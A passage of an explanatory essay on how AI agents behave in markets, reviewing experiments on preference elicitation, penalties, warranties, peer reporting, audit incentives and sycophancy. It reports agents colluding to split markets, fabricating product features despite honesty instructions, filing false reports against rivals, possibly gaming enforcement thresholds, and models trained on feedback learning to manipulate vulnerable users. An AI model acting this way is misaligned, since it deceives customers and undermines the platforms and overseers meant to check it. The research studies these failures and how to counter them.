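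Inverso and colleagues distinguish between properties that follow from a market's rules alone and properties that also depend on how agents behave. A proof from the rules can establish that no trade violates the order of priority, or that the market never comes to rest with a buyer offering more than a seller is asking. Showing that agents won't manipulate the timing of their orders, or that there will be enough buyers and sellers, also requires a model of the agents.

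Their position paper includes no experiment, but a version of the idea could prevent some of the failures described earlier. A booking platform might prove that no agent can exceed its spending limit, or buy a non-refundable ticket without asking first. Such a proof covers only what the rules mention. The platform could limit waits to six hours for everyone, but proving that the software enforces this limit wouldn't show whether a particular traveller would rather wait seven hours and save $300.

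### An agent that misreads its principal

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Hitzig and colleagues studied what happens when agents trade for people they know little about. Anthropic employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then negotiated trades on each person's behalf with other participants' agents. Participants also ranked ten books so the researchers could check how well each agent understood its principal.

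The agents ordered 61% of the pairs of books as their principals did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but agents could still easily end up with books their principals didn't want. According to *The Market Is the Reward*, the 201 people the agents traded for scored an average of 0.55 on their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. Imprecise representation of their preferences accounted for 85% of the shortfall. By that estimate, agents that knew the rankings exactly would have reached about 0.84, and better trading could have added only another 0.05.

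Prices couldn't have made up for this. Suppose Ana would pay $8 for a history book and $2 for a crime novel, but her agent believes the reverse. Both books cost $5. The agent buys the crime novel for $3 more than it is worth to her and turns down the history book, which would have gained her $3. The market has worked properly, since the price reflects every bid and the seller is happy. Hayek's firms could respond sensibly to the price of tin because they knew what they needed tin for, but Ana's agent knows only the price of each book and not which one she wants.

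Ana can return the crime novel, and if the agent loses money on returns, it has a reason to do better. But the return shows only that this book was wrong, not whether she dislikes crime novels, dislikes the author or has already read it. The agent might need many returns to find out what it would have learned from one more question.

The experiment is limited because the participants worked for the company that makes the agents, and because a disappointing book does little harm. Preferences among books may also be harder to convey than a wish for a cheap hotel near the station. Still, the agents had every opportunity to trade, and Anthropic reports that they traded well once they started.

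### Learning from past choices

If a short chat isn't enough, an agent might learn more from what its principal has done. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, an agent with no information about the person predicted 65% of later choices. Seeing 13 earlier choices added nine percentage points, while reading written instructions instead added six. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the more difficult questions. Nearly everyone makes the same choice when one lottery is plainly better, so an easy question reveals little about an individual.

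Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Choices had a larger advantage among people whose decisions departed more often from the standard economic theory of risk. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may have more complicated preferences, which show up in what they choose even if they can't put them into words.

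What people say and what they do can also conflict. When agents had both a person's written instructions and her past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A person's choice of supplier may therefore decide which apparent objective her agent pursues. It isn't obvious which one the agent should follow, because past choices reflect impulses and mistakes as well as preferences. For example, someone who keeps ordering takeaway food may have told the agent to buy vegetables because she wants to break that habit.

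Past choices help an agent predict what its principal wants, but they don't prevent it from doing something else. Economists have studied a way to constrain an agent without paying it, called delegated choice. The agent looks through the options and proposes one, and the principal commits in advance to the kind of proposal she will accept. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), a reading list on the subject, reports that a principal who accepts only proposals worth at least a certain amount to her can secure half of what she would expect to get if she saw every option and chose for herself. If the values of the options are independent draws from the same distribution, that share rises to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%.

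These guarantees hold even if the agent is pursuing its own interests, so they would apply to a shopping agent that earns commissions. They require the principal to know what a proposal is worth when she sees it, which is much easier than describing every acceptable proposal in advance. The traveller might never think to rule out a 29-hour wait, but she would reject one if she saw it. However, someone has to review each proposal, and she misses good options that the agent has no reason to propose.

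### What a well-informed agent gives away

Telling an agent more about yourself has another drawback, because sellers can learn about you from how it shops. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) had one AI agent buy headphones from another. In half of the 720 conversations, the buying agent's instructions described a customer, such as a graduate student on a very tight budget or a consultant who travelled often, but gave no dollar amount. The study had assigned each of the six descriptions a maximum price, from $50 for the student to $500 for a serious audiophile. A third agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

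On average, the estimate rose by $100 for every $100 increase in the assigned maximum, and the typical error was $48. Removing all financial language from the descriptions reduced the rise to $85. Deleting every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations reduced it only to $93, because the agent's questions were enough to reveal what kind of customer it represented. For example, a student's agent asks whether a better model is worth another $40, while an audiophile's agent asks about sound quality.

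In the other conversations, the buyer had an exact budget and an order to keep it secret, but no description of the customer. The estimate rose by only $21 for each $100, and the typical error was $92. This protects the customer better, but the agent knows much less about what she wants. Alavi and Nozari argue that no instruction can prevent the leak, because the agent reveals the information by doing its job faithfully. They suggest an anonymising intermediary between buyer and seller, rotating the descriptions, or pooling information across buyers. Each of these makes the agent's service less personal.

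The leak matters because a seller who knows the most you would pay can charge nearly that much. The audiophile would pay up to $500 for headphones, so buying them for $250 leaves her $250 better off than paying her maximum. A seller who guessed her limit might ask for $480, leaving her only $20 better off. She could avoid this if another shop sold the same headphones for $250, so the danger is greatest where each buyer negotiates privately or there is only one seller.

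The experiment doesn't show that sellers do this. The seller in it was told to be honest and not to push expensive products, and nobody used the estimates to set a price. The researchers also chose the maximum prices themselves, so the third agent was estimating what they imagined a customer would pay, not what a real consultant would pay. Claude Haiku 4.5 played all three parts, and a model may be unusually good at interpreting the behavior of another copy of itself.

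A buyer's own agent can also use what it knows against her. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes "agent surveillance pricing", in which an agent recommends more expensive goods on average when it infers that its principal is wealthy. The definition is based only on the agent's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't require intent. A wealthy buyer may want better goods, so a difference in price isn't always a failure. It is plainly a failure when she has told the agent to ignore what she can afford and it recommends the more expensive goods anyway.

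### What payments leave out

An agent that knows exactly what its principal wants may still have reason to neglect part of it. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't capture. A stronger incentive for the measured task can make a worker less useful overall.

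The same thing can happen to a firm that supplies shopping agents. Suppose its engineers have 10 hours to divide between finding lower prices and protecting customers' data, and that *h* hours spent on either task is worth 10√*h* to customers. If they spend five hours on each, each task is worth 22.4, for a total of 44.7. Then a comparison site begins to rank agents by how much money they save, and the firm's sales depend on its rank. The engineers spend all 10 hours on prices. The value of the savings rises from 22.4 to 31.6, so the agent looks better in the ranking, but the total value to customers falls from 44.7 to 31.6.

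Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests that an employer can weaken the incentive for the measured task or pay a fixed wage. The employer can also give the two tasks to different workers or restrict what workers may do. For example, one AI agent might search for low prices and earn a commission, while another, which earns nothing from sales, controls access to the customer's data. Separating tasks and restricting workers both work by assigning permissions, so they are closer to a rule set in advance than to a price.

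Payments also give more weight to the wants of people with more money. Suppose two people want the last seat on a flight. One would find it convenient and would pay $900, while the other urgently needs to get home but can afford only $400. An auction gives the seat to the first, even if both agents represent their principals perfectly. *Virtual Agent Economies* warns that agent markets could make inequality worse, and it considers auctions designed to allocate resources fairly. An organiser could give everyone an equal amount of a currency that has no other use, so that a high bid would mean only that someone wanted that item more than the other items available. This might work for seats in university lectures, but an airline wants to be paid in ordinary money.

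People who can afford a better agent may gain a second advantage. *The Market Is the Reward* reports that in *Project Deal*, an earlier trading experiment by Anthropic, the same bicycle sold for $65 through a stronger Claude model and $38 through a weaker one. In the six simulated worlds where Claude models read the news, the size of this advantage depended on the payoff rule. When the sponsor paid the monitor for new evidence, principals with the stronger model earned about 12.5 units more than those with the weaker one. When the sponsor paid for every report, the difference was 2.9 units, give or take 3.9, so there may have been no difference. The rule that paid for new evidence settled more contracts correctly, but a better agent also brought a clearer advantage under it, and the researchers didn't establish why.

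### An experiment that would settle the point

*The Market Is the Reward* lists six tests of its position, and nobody has run any of them with real people. One is whether a market does better than combining the same information in some other way. A longer version of Project Swap could answer that question for the specification gap.

The same people would trade over ten rounds, and every agent would begin with the same five-minute chat and keep its memory between rounds. After each round, participants would privately rate the book they received. In one group, the rating would determine the agent's budget for the next round. In a second group, the agent would see the rating, but its budget would not depend on it. In a third group, the agents would never see the ratings, but their principals would answer 13 questions about pairs of books before the first round.

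All three groups would be scored on participants' own rankings. If the first group came closer to the attainable score than the second, the payoff would be helping beyond the information in the rating. If the two improved equally, a market would have no advantage over asking people what they thought. If the third group was ahead from the first round, it would be better to ask before the agent acted.

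The researchers should also track something that nobody pays for, such as how much each agent reveals about its principal while haggling. Holmström and Milgrom's argument implies that agents in the first group would reveal more as the ratings improved. Giving half the participants twice as much to spend would show how far the results depended on wealth. The claim that markets can supply the missing objective would pass this test if the first group did best on its own rankings, revealed no more than the others, and served its poorer members about as well as its richer ones.

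## Do agents change their conduct when it is penalised?

A penalty can change an agent's conduct indirectly, by prompting the firm behind it to act, or directly, if the agent adapts when notice of the penalty appears in its context. Much of the hope for agent markets depends on the direct response, but training may not have made an agent react to a fine or a falling balance.

Researchers have mostly studied whether agents respond to penalties by putting language models in simulated markets. These simulations have no human deployer who could change an agent's instructions, so they test how the agent reacts, not how the firm deploying it would.

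### Promises and threats in a prompt

The simplest way to penalise an agent is to threaten it in its instructions. Su tried this with 60 tasks that a program could check, such as finding a 90-minute slot in several people's calendars. One version of the prompt was neutral, and the other told the agent that its bonus and job depended on success. A small model solved 54 tasks with the neutral prompt and 52 with the threat, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.62).

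The experiment could have detected only a large effect. The model already solved nearly every task in three of the four categories, which left 15 scheduling tasks on which a threat might have helped. It solved nine of those without the threat and eight with it.

Su argues that a threat of this kind isn't really an incentive. An incentive has to be something the principal can set and the agent can observe. It also has to depend on checked results rather than the agent's own report, and change what the agent can do or what it receives. This agent was never going to be paid a bonus. For comparison, Su sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with more computing time, and gave every task an outside check and a second attempt after a failure. Success rose to 60 out of 60, at 4.8 times the cost. This shows that a better-equipped agent does better work. It doesn't show that an agent will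 work harder to keep its equipment, because tasks were assigned to the stronger model for their value, regardless of what any agent had done before.

Penalties might still change an agent's conduct even if they can't improve its performance, because an agent that can call a jacket "fully waterproof" can also leave out that claim.

### Fines for dividing a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed test of real penalties. Language models ran two firms that could each make the same two goods. In each round, each firm chose how much of each good to produce, and the price of a good fell as its total output rose. Economists call this a Cournot market. The agents saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes for themselves, but couldn't message each other.

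Firms in such a market can avoid competing by dividing it, so that one makes nearly all of the first good and the other nearly all of the second. To detect this, the researchers measured how unevenly each firm split its output between the goods and how concentrated the production of each good was. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a monopoly. If one firm makes 80 units and the other makes 5, it is 0.89. The researchers compared both measures with what ordinary self-interested competition would produce, then graded each run from tier 0 (no sign of collusion) to tier 4 (severe).

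They tested three regimes. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, the prompt also contained a written ban on collusion and market division, with nothing to enforce it. In the third, the researchers published a chart of offences, penalties and ways back to good standing, and a program enforced it:

| Status | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice, at no cost | Expires after a set time |
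| Fined | 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, rising with repeated offences, and at least $200 | A clean record, or a credit earned by two rounds of improvement |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires after that period |

The program checked for fixed statistical signs of collusion, such as high concentration or two firms changing their output in the same direction at once. It could impose only the penalties on the chart, and it logged each one. It never altered the quantities an agent chose, except during a suspension. Every round, both agents' prompts included a notice of each firm's status, the penalties it faced and how it could recover.

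Suppose a firm earns $1,000 a round by competing and $1,300 by dividing the market. Under the deterrence condition, a first-level fine of $455 makes collusion unprofitable only if it is imposed at least 66% of the time. A third-level fine takes the whole $1,300, so it needs to be imposed only about 23% of the time.

The researchers ran each regime 90 times, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing against themselves and against one another:

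| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect. Grok-4 Fast colluded less under it, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more, with its average tier rising from 2.9 to 3.6. Enforced penalties reduced the average tier in all six pairings of models. If the penalties had no effect, all six averages would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

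However, the chart alone did not make the agents comply. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. That is nearly five fines per run, which suggests that the agents mostly reacted to penalties after receiving them.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines, because the notices both warned each firm and told it how to recover. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the fines from that of the notices. The researchers also adjusted the penalties in preliminary runs, whereas the ban was a single fixed text.

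The program penalised firms for much the same patterns that the researchers used to grade collusion, so an agent that learned to stay just inside the thresholds would appear to have reformed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game the thresholds.

These patterns do not always harm buyers either. The researchers modelled their market on an earlier experiment in which agents often settled on a split of about 80 units to 5. With that experiment's costs and demand, ordinary competition would supply about 73 units of each good at a price of 63, whereas the 80-to-5 split would supply 85 units at 57.5. The price would be lower under the split because each firm specialises in the good it makes more cheaply. Total profits fell by 16% under the penalties, but the fines themselves accounted for part of the fall.

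### False advertising

An instruction to be honest works no better than a written ban. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote product listings for a simulated marketplace. When they had to compete for buyers, they invented features in 63–80% of listings, depending on the model, despite instructions to be truthful.

A real marketplace can't check every claim, so the researchers designed a penalty that uses only the rate of customer complaints. Each round, a seller loses reputation equal to

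*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*).

Here *D* is the complaint rate, *τ* is the complaint rate that the platform does not penalise, and *r* is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1. The parameter *c* sets the overall severity, and *λ* makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers.

The allowance *τ* protects honest sellers. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, the penalty is half the complaint rate with no allowance, and a seller regains 10% of its lost reputation each round. An honest seller then loses 0.025 a round, and its reputation settles where recovery matches that loss:

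0.1 × (1 − *r*) = 0.025, so *r* = 0.75.

A seller that does nothing wrong stays at 3.75 stars out of five. With an allowance of 7.5%, roughly what the researchers used, it would lose nothing. The other adjustment increases the penalty for sellers with good reputations, which is needed because misled buyers are less likely to complain about a seller they trust. The researchers set *λ* at about 3.6, so a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as a seller with none for the same excess complaints.

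A selling agent with a low rating attracts fewer customers, so it misleads fewer people even if it keeps lying. To make the listings more honest, the researchers added a short note to an agent's context whenever its reputation fell. The note reminded the agent to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. In every model they tested, the agents then fabricated much less. Agents whose ratings stayed high whatever they wrote never received the note, and they went on fabricating. A comparison with a placebo note, given at matching times, indicated that the reminder alone didn't explain the change.

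These agents responded to a penalty only when something in their context drew attention to it. In a real market, the deployer would normally have to add such a note, and it has a reason to do so if lying loses more sales than it wins. The agent's response to the penalty would then depend on the deployer's response.

Ratings also take time to accumulate. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, in which buyers see a rating only some rounds after the sale. Both buyers and sellers ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Sellers chose both the actual and the advertised quality of their goods, and buyers learned the actual quality only after paying. When ratings were the only check on sellers, the sellers exploited them and misrepresented their goods without being told to. Human sellers do something similar.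 Lei and colleagues cite research in which negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

The researchers then let sellers attach a warranty backed by a deposit. A buyer who received worse goods than advertised could pay a small fee to challenge the seller and collect the deposit. Suppose a high-quality item sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, while a low-quality one costs $3. An honest seller earns $4, and one that sells the low-quality item as high-quality earns $7. If the deposit is $8, a dishonest seller that is challenged loses $1. Lying under warranty then earns less on average than honesty if buyers challenge more than 37.5% of the false claims. A seller can still lie without a warranty, but buyers may wonder why it didn't offer one.

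Warranties reduced deception. They also kept buyers and sellers better off overall, even when the researchers tempted sellers to cheat by sending them messages about financial trouble. The same pattern appeared in an earlier experiment with human buyers and AI sellers. But the simulated warranty was easier to enforce than most real ones would be, because buyers learned the true quality with certainty and every challenge was decided correctly. Real buyers can't always verify a claim by using the product, as with a vitamin sold as "clinically tested".

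### When agents report one another

A platform could also ask agents to report misconduct, which takes less effort than monitoring everyone. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three settings: marketing agents competing for attention on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing firms sharing a lake. Half the agents in each setting were bad. Some of these had instructions to win by any means, and others ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings.

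At first, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported. The specially trained bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones. In the social media and chatbot settings, they also filed false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained or told them to. As a result, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because removing a firm that overfishes leaves more fish for the others, while removing any rival helps a marketing agent.

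The researchers tried four improvements. The first was to have a small language model check each report before removing anyone. The second was to remove the reporter as well if the report was false. The third gave each agent a reliability score based on its past reports:

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*),

where *v* is the number of its reports that proved valid and *f* the number that proved false. A new agent starts at 2/3. The platform adds up the scores of those who report an agent and checks the accusation only when the total reaches 2/3.

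This still lets an agent hide false reports among honest ones. An agent with ten valid and ten false reports scores 0.52, and its score stays near 0.5 however long it keeps up this mix. The fourth improvement makes each false report count for more than the last. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and so on, the same agent's score falls to 0.07, and it would take ten reports from such agents to trigger one check.

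The table shows how well each method separated specially trained bad agents from good ones. A score of 1 means the platform did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| What the platform does with reports | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the accused immediately | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checks first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Checks, and removes false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
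| Uses reliability scores | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Uses scores with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters did worse than chance among the chatbots because good agents and the checking model sometimes made honest mistakes. This method did very well against agents explicitly told to abuse the system, because they filed so many false reports. Scores with growing penalties were the most dependable, coming first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. The best method wrongly removed half as many agents as immediate removal did, while catching bad agents at the same rate.

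These results concern which agents remain in a market, not whether any agent improves. Removal works even on an agent that ignores every penalty, but only if the agent stays out. Ye and Steinhardt kept the population fixed, so a removed agent couldn't return under a new name.

### Why a larger penalty can fail

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* why larger penalties don't always work better. Their argument comes from the economics of crime and depends on the auditor having incentives too.

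Suppose an agent gains 4 by cheating if nobody checks, and ends up 16 worse off than an honest agent if an auditor catches it. An audit costs the auditor 1 and earns it 10 if it catches a cheat. Let *a* be the chance of an audit and *m* the chance that the agent cheats. The agent has no preference between cheating and honesty when

4(1 − *a*) − 16*a* = 0, so *a* = 0.2.

The auditor has no preference between auditing and not auditing when

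10*m* − 1 = 0, so *m* = 0.1.

These are the only rates at which neither side can gain by changing its own. If agents cheated less than 10% of the time, audits would cost more than they earned, so auditors would stop. Cheating would then become profitable again.

Now raise the penalty from 16 to 36. At the old audit rate, cheating loses the agent 4 on average, so agents stop. But the auditors now catch nobody, so they cut back until cheating pays again:

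4(1 − *a*) − 36*a* = 0, so *a* = 0.1.

The larger penalty has halved the number of audits, which saves money, but cheating is still at 10% because its rate depends on the auditor's costs and rewards, not on the penalty. Cheating would fall if audits were cheaper or the auditor were paid more for each cheat caught. If that payment rose from 10 to 20, the cheating rate would fall to 5%.

The auditor's fear of mistakes matters as well. If accusing an honest agent costs the auditor 5, auditing breaks even when

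10*m* − 5(1 − *m*) − 1 = 0, so *m* = 0.4.

Cheating quadruples. A platform that punishes every mistaken report may therefore discourage the reports it needs.

This problem disappears if the auditor can't cut back. For example, if the law required audits of one output in five, the penalty of 36 would deter cheating completely. The program in *Institutional AI* checked every round automatically, so its checks never lapsed, whereas the private regulators in the model by Bova and colleagues became complacent. Giving the penalty to whoever catches the cheat also helps, as TruthMarketTwin does with the deposit. In the example, cheating would fall to about 6% if the auditor kept a penalty of 16, and below 3% if the auditor kept a penalty of 36. But auditors who profit from catches have a reason to invent them, so someone else must decide whether the agent cheated.

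The calculation assumes that both sides know the odds and settle at the balancing point. Agarwal and colleagues show that agents learning gradually may never settle there, so both rates could keep shifting. They propose changing the rewards as the two sides learn, and tested this by training two copies of a small coding model. One copy wrote a program or declined to answer, and the other looked for a test that the program would fail. An algorithm chose among eight sets of rewards based on the results so far.

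The share of tasks on which the first copy submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, while under fixed rewards it stayed at about 60%. On a separate set of 400 problems, the model submitted wrong programs for 57% when trained with changing rewards and 84% when trained with a simple fixed reward for correct answers. Some of that improvement came from the model declining to answer more often, and it solved fewer of these problems than the model trained with the fixed reward. The researchers trained each version only once. The rewards also changed the model's weights, so the experiment shows what retraining can do, not how a finished agent would respond to a fine.

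### Testing real firms and their agents

Su proposes a randomised trial on a working product, comparing agents whose resources depend on their record with agents whose resources stay the same. A trial in a real online marketplace could also separate the agent's reaction from the firm's. The marketplace would randomly assign firms that use selling agents to four groups:

- The firm pays a fine for each false listing, and a notice of the fine immediately appears in the agent's context.
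- The firm pays the same fine on its monthly bill, and the agent receives no notice.
- The agent receives a notice that its listing was false, but nobody pays a fine.
- Nobody receives a notice or pays a fine.

Inspectors would buy a random sample of products and compare them with their listings, so the results wouldn't depend on complaints. The marketplace would also ask firms to record every change to an agent's model or instructions.

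If listings in the first group improved within hours and nobody had changed the instructions, the agents themselves would be responding. If the third group improved just as much, the cause would be the notice rather than the money. The second group could improve only through the firms, and the records would show what they had changed. Withdrawing the fines after a few months would show whether the improvement lasted. An agent that had only reacted to notices would probably return to its earlier conduct, while one with new instructions might not.

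The trial would have to be large. Detecting a fall in false listings from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 listings in each group, even if every listing were independent. Listings by copies of one agent aren't independent, so the trial would need many firms and several different models.

A second trial could test the argument about larger penalties. In some product categories, the marketplace would fix the share of listings that auditors check. In others, it would pay auditors for each false listing they found and let them decide how many to check. It would then double the fine in both groups of categories. If Agarwal and colleagues are right, false listings would fall where the audit rate was fixed. Where auditors set their own rate, they would eventually check fewer listings, and sellers would lie roughly as often as before.

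## Does competition reward good conduct or bad?

Competition for customers corrects an agent's misconduct only if the customers notice it and mind it. If they like it, competition makes it more common. Recent experiments have found both harm that customers miss and harm that they like, though many of these experiments used simulated customers.

### Training on what sells

The selling agents that Yang and colleagues studied invented product features when they had to compete for buyers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on whatever won customers over. Each model read a real product description and wrote two sales pitches for it. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, then chose the pitch they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the winning pitches and, in a second method,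 also trained it to predict what the customers had thought. They did the same with campaign statements for voters and news posts for social media users.

They then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per setting, while GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims. These are the results for the second method:

| Setting and model | Win rate above 50%, in points | False messages before training | False messages after training |
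|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case made of "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description didn't mention silicone. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the elections and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often on social media.

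The paper's headline result for sales pairs a 6.3% increase with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised deception by only 5.7%. The 14% is a relative increase from a low base, equal to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

Even if Llama had won with every pitch that GPT-4o flagged as false, those pitches would account for at most 1.3 of the 5.9 points of extra sales. The rest came from pitches that were more persuasive but not detectably false. A developer could probably filter out the false pitches and keep most of the gain, but these customers gave it no reason to.

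Real people also chose the trained model's pitches over the untrained Llama's in 56% of 925 comparisons. They never received a product, though, so they couldn't discover a false claim and stop buying. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications. When the researchers described the simulated people by age, education and income instead of biographies, false product claims and populism still increased, but election disinformation no longer increased on average.

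A company's rules can restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune an OpenAI model on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

An earlier experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), trained models on ratings, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who reviewed conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Most customers would also have nothing to complain about,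 so the product's reputation could remain excellent.

### Flattery that users prefer

When a watch case arrives, the buyer may discover that it isn't silicone, but flattery may never disappoint the person who receives it. Researchers call an assistant *sycophantic* if it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a quarrel. The forum had blamed the writer in every case, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

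They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. People who talked to the affirming assistant rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. But they also rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because developers train models to satisfy users and flattery keeps users coming back.

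This comparison may exaggerate the appeal of flattery, since the alternative was an assistant that told people they were wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) also included a neutral assistant. 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

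That leaves 45% who wanted something else, so a firm could make money by selling a franker assistant. Competition might then give people a choice of styles instead of driving out honest assistants. But even a small preference for flattery can be worth a lot to a firm. Suppose an assistant costs $20 a month and 90% of subscribers renew each month. The average subscriber stays for ten months and pays $200. If flattery raises the renewal rate to 92%, the average subscriber stays for 12.5 months and pays $250, a quarter more.

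Subscribers would find it hard to tell how the flattery was harming them. In another of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, for three weeks. Those with the flattering assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions afterward than those with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Someone who feels a little less satisfied with her friends has no obvious reason to blame her assistant. Some of the harm also falls on people who aren't the customer, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

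None of these experiments tracked whether people paid for an assistant or cancelled it, but records of real conversations provide some evidence about use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This correlation may not be causal, because people who are already attached to a chatbot may both invite such messages and keep talking. Developers also don't always give in to users' preferences. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o.

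### Worse deals that customers don't notice

Customers can also fail to notice an ordinary financial loss. In Project Deal, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them, with no human involvement once trading began. It ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

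Agents running the stronger model, Opus, got better prices. For the same item, they received $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, when the average price was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no reliable effect, so people with the weaker model couldn't easily make up the difference with better instructions.

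Participants saw the results of all four markets before rating them, but didn't know which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku ones. If people chose at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

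If customers can't tell the difference, a firm could switch them to a cheaper model and keep the savings. These participants were volunteers trading second-hand goods with colleagues, so they may have cared less about a few dollars than ordinary shoppers do. But they also had more information, because ordinary shoppers never find out what a different agent would have paid.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that buy for people, which can easily compare many offers, notice what their principals miss. In a market simulated by Microsoft, customers' agents searched for businesses such as restaurants and negotiated with the businesses' own agents. Under ideal search conditions, leading models came close to the best possible result for customers. But their performance fell sharply as the market grew, and every model had a strong tendency to accept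 the first proposal it received.

Bansal and colleagues report that when AI agents chose between businesses, fast responses had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Suppose a restaurant that replies first is ten times as likely to get an order as a better restaurant that replies second. The better restaurant would get one order in 11, and its owner would gain more from a faster agent than from better food. The experiment used synthetic businesses and 2025 models, and newer models may compare offers more carefully.

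Buying agents may also fail to use information about a seller's honesty. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers. One fraudster controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Whenever the reputation of one of its sellers fell below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the fraudster replaced that seller with a new one that started at 0.8.

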